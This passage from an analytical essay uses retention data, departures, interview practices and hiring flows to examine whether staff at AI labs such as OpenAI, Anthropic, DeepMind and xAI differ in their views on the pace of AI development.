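Both firms rely on public information, and SignalFire's comes from LinkedIn profiles. SignalFire's figure for Meta covers the whole company, because LinkedIn does not list Meta's AI staff separately, and SignalFire left out xAI because it was too new. The retention figures cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, and the latest edition, SignalFire (2026), does not update them.

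A lab's retention rate limits how far departures can have changed opinion there. Suppose OpenAI hired 1,000 people, 200 of them accelerationists, and lost 330 within two years. If none of the 330 were accelerationists, the accelerationist share of those remaining would rise from 20% to 30%. At Anthropic's retention rate, it would rise to 25%. In a less extreme case, where non-accelerationists left at 20% a year and accelerationists at 10%, 674 people would remain, close to the number expected at OpenAI's real retention rate, and the accelerationist share would be 24%.

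The people who leave a lab may not be its cautious employees. In 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one it lost, and it now hires about two. Five current and former employees told Nolan that people left for reasons including cash from rivals, poor morale, shares in companies about to go public, and frustration over Google's position in the AI race. Some researchers also disliked the shift from open-ended science to improving Google's Gemini models. Nolan doesn't mention anyone who left because DeepMind was moving too fast, and the frustration over Google's position suggests that a few left because DeepMind was moving too slowly.

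### The safety staff who left OpenAI

The departures that best fit the self-selection argument happened at OpenAI in 2024. Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety (the control of future, highly capable systems) remained by August. The OpenAI reply that Goldman quoted defended the company's safety record but gave no other count. Goldman's Fortune headline said "nearly half" had left, but by October *End of an Era*, in the newsletter Obsolete, was citing Fortune for "more than half".

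Kokotajlo's estimate is plausible, because Goldman and an earlier report in Fortune (2024) together named 13 people who had left, close to the 14 his figures imply. He may not have counted all 13. OpenAI reportedly fired one of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, for leaking information.

Several of the 13, including Jan Leike, Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman, went on to build AI at other companies. Their moves are clearer evidence of distrust of OpenAI than of opposition to fast progress.

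Fourteen departures also did little to change opinion across the company, which had grown by nearly 1,000 people in a year, to 1,700, according to Obsolete. If, for example, 20% of the 770 people employed in November 2023 were accelerationists, all 770 stayed, and 40% of the 930 newcomers were accelerationists, the accelerationist share would have risen to 31%. Adding 14 cautious people back would lower it by only a quarter of a percentage point. If OpenAI became more accelerationist in 2024, the new hires probably contributed far more than the safety researchers' exits.

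### The share of staff in safety roles

The 30 people in Kokotajlo's estimate would have been 3.9% of OpenAI's staff in November 2023, and the 16 were about 0.9% of the 1,700 people employed a year later. Much of the fall in percentage is due to the company's growth, because 30 people would have been 1.8% of 1,700.

The percentage mostly reflects how managers allocated jobs, so it is weak evidence that the other 99% are indifferent to safety. SignalFire found that human resources and recruiting made up 9.2% of staff across six frontier labs, finance 5.1% and legal 2.3%, but these shares don't show that employees care more about recruitment than about extinction. Kokotajlo's count also excludes people who work on the safety of current models.

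Reorganisations can lower a count of safety staff by team name without changing anyone's opinion. Kokotajlo said some of the remaining safety researchers moved to teams where they could do similar work. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and spread the staff among other teams. Axios (2026) reported that the company dismantled its "mission alignment" team in February 2026.

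A safety job doesn't rule out accelerationist views either. An engineer may work on alignment because reliable models would let companies move faster.

### The exits from xAI

In the same newsletter, dated 12 February 2026, Axios noted that several xAI employees had announced their departures. Elon Musk reorganised the company after two co-founders said they were leaving. Axios, like Entrepreneur, gave no reasons for these exits. Readers could easily have taken the exits for protests, because the newsletter's main story was about AI insiders warning of the technology's dangers, including some who had quit over them.

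At least one xAI co-founder, Ross Nordeen, has since gone to Anthropic. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) listed him among the company's notable hires of the previous six months. He moved from the lab with no signers on the launch list of *Pacing the Frontier* to the lab with the most, but Anthropic's shares were also rising fast.

The people who stayed at xAI seem hard to recruit away. In August the recruitment firm Christian & Timbers ranked the technology companies whose staff are hardest to poach, and put Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI third, according to the Thai site RYT9 (2026). This is one firm's judgement, but if it is roughly right, employees' loyalty to a lab is a poor guide to their views on how fast AI should be developed, since Anthropic and xAI differ about as much as any two labs in how they talk about risk.

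### What interviewers select for

Anthropic and OpenAI recruit from much the same companies. Google was the largest source of recruits for both, followed by Meta, according to The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers. Any large difference in their staff's opinions would therefore have to come mainly from who applies, whom the interviewers choose, and what happens after people join.

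Anthropic puts every applicant through a culture interview. Nick Lewis, who recruits its sales staff, said in SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) that the company is "comfortable turning away even top-tier talent" who do not share its mission and values. One applicant told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the interviewer asked how they would feel if Anthropic someday gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. An accelerationist who answered honestly would probably object to giving up the ambitions as well as to losing the money, so the question comes close to testing for accelerationist views.

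Not everyone faced that question. Two former employees said that earlier interviews had not included it, and other applicants remembered a milder one about trading revenue for safety. Applicants can also learn what to say. One wrote on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, that he had admitted he would be unhappy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". Some candidates pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching.

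Preparation of this kind could undo much of the screening. If 20% of applicants were accelerationists, and the interview rejected half of them and a tenth of everyone else, accelerationists would make up 12% of those who passed. If coaching cut their failure rate from 50% to 20%, they would make up 18%, and the additional ones would have concealed their views to pass.

OpenAI's published guidance filters applicants less. OpenAI's *Interview guide* seeks people passionate about "building safe AGI for all of humanity" and recommends reading the company's charter. OpenAI (2025) described the work to applicants as "intense and fast-paced". The company's *Core values* asks for urgency and adds, "When in doubt, scale it up."

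A cautious engineer may be glad to work with urgency, which here means working hard, and most accelerationists would say they want AGI to be safe. But someone who thinks larger models are the main danger could hardly endorse the line about scale, so it may put off some of the most cautious applicants, as Anthropic's interview may put off some of the keenest accelerationists. Neither company seems to have published how many people it rejects for their beliefs.

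### Reading the moves to Anthropic

SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. The ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1, also in Anthropic's favor. If engineers move to labs whose views they share, these ratios suggest a strong preference for the lab that talks most about risk.

But a fast-growing company would win such a vote even if nobody cared about risk. Suppose that two labs, A and B, lose the same fraction of their staff each year, and that the leavers choose at random among vacancies. The number who go from B to A is proportional to B's staff (N_B) times A's vacancies, which are roughly its growth rate times its staff (g_A·N_A). The reverse flow works the same way, so

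moves from B to A / moves from A to B = (N_B · g_A·N_A) / (N_A · g_B·N_B) = g_A / g_B

The labs' sizes cancel out, leaving only their growth rates. With Zeki's figures, about 5.6 people would move from DeepMind to Anthropic for each one who moved the other way, and the equivalent figure for OpenAI would be about 1.6. OpenAI's staff also left more often than Anthropic's (33% against 20% over two years), which raises its figure to about 2.6. Growth could therefore explain around half of the observed ratio for DeepMind, but growth and departure rates together could explain only a third of the ratio for OpenAI. These estimates are rough because the growth rates and the moves cover different years.

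Anthropic's caution is a plausible reason that OpenAI staff moved there. Leike did so after complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" at OpenAI. Dario Amodei has boasted that his staff turned down $100 million offers from Meta, according to Fortune (2025), which is hard to explain by pay alone. But he was promoting his company, and employees who stayed also kept shares that later rose sharply. SignalFire attributed Anthropic's appeal to autonomy, flexible work, the absence of office politics over titles and engineers' fondness for Claude models, and did not mention safety.

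More recent moves appear to reveal even less about employees' views on the pace of AI development. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, Nolan reported. Meta and OpenAI together hired more of them than Anthropic did, and Meta's chief executive complains about his rivals' talk of doom. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Amodei has worried that new recruits are coming for the money and not the mission. According to Exame, even people who joined at the end of 2025 had seen their stakes grow fivefold.

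Caution was probably a stronger motive for people who moved to Anthropic early than for those who joined later, and the early group is now a minority there. A workforce that grows by 152% in a year is 2.52 times its former size, so at least 60% of its members joined during that year. If Anthropic's research and engineering staff kept growing at that average rate, most of them joined after SignalFire published its ratios.
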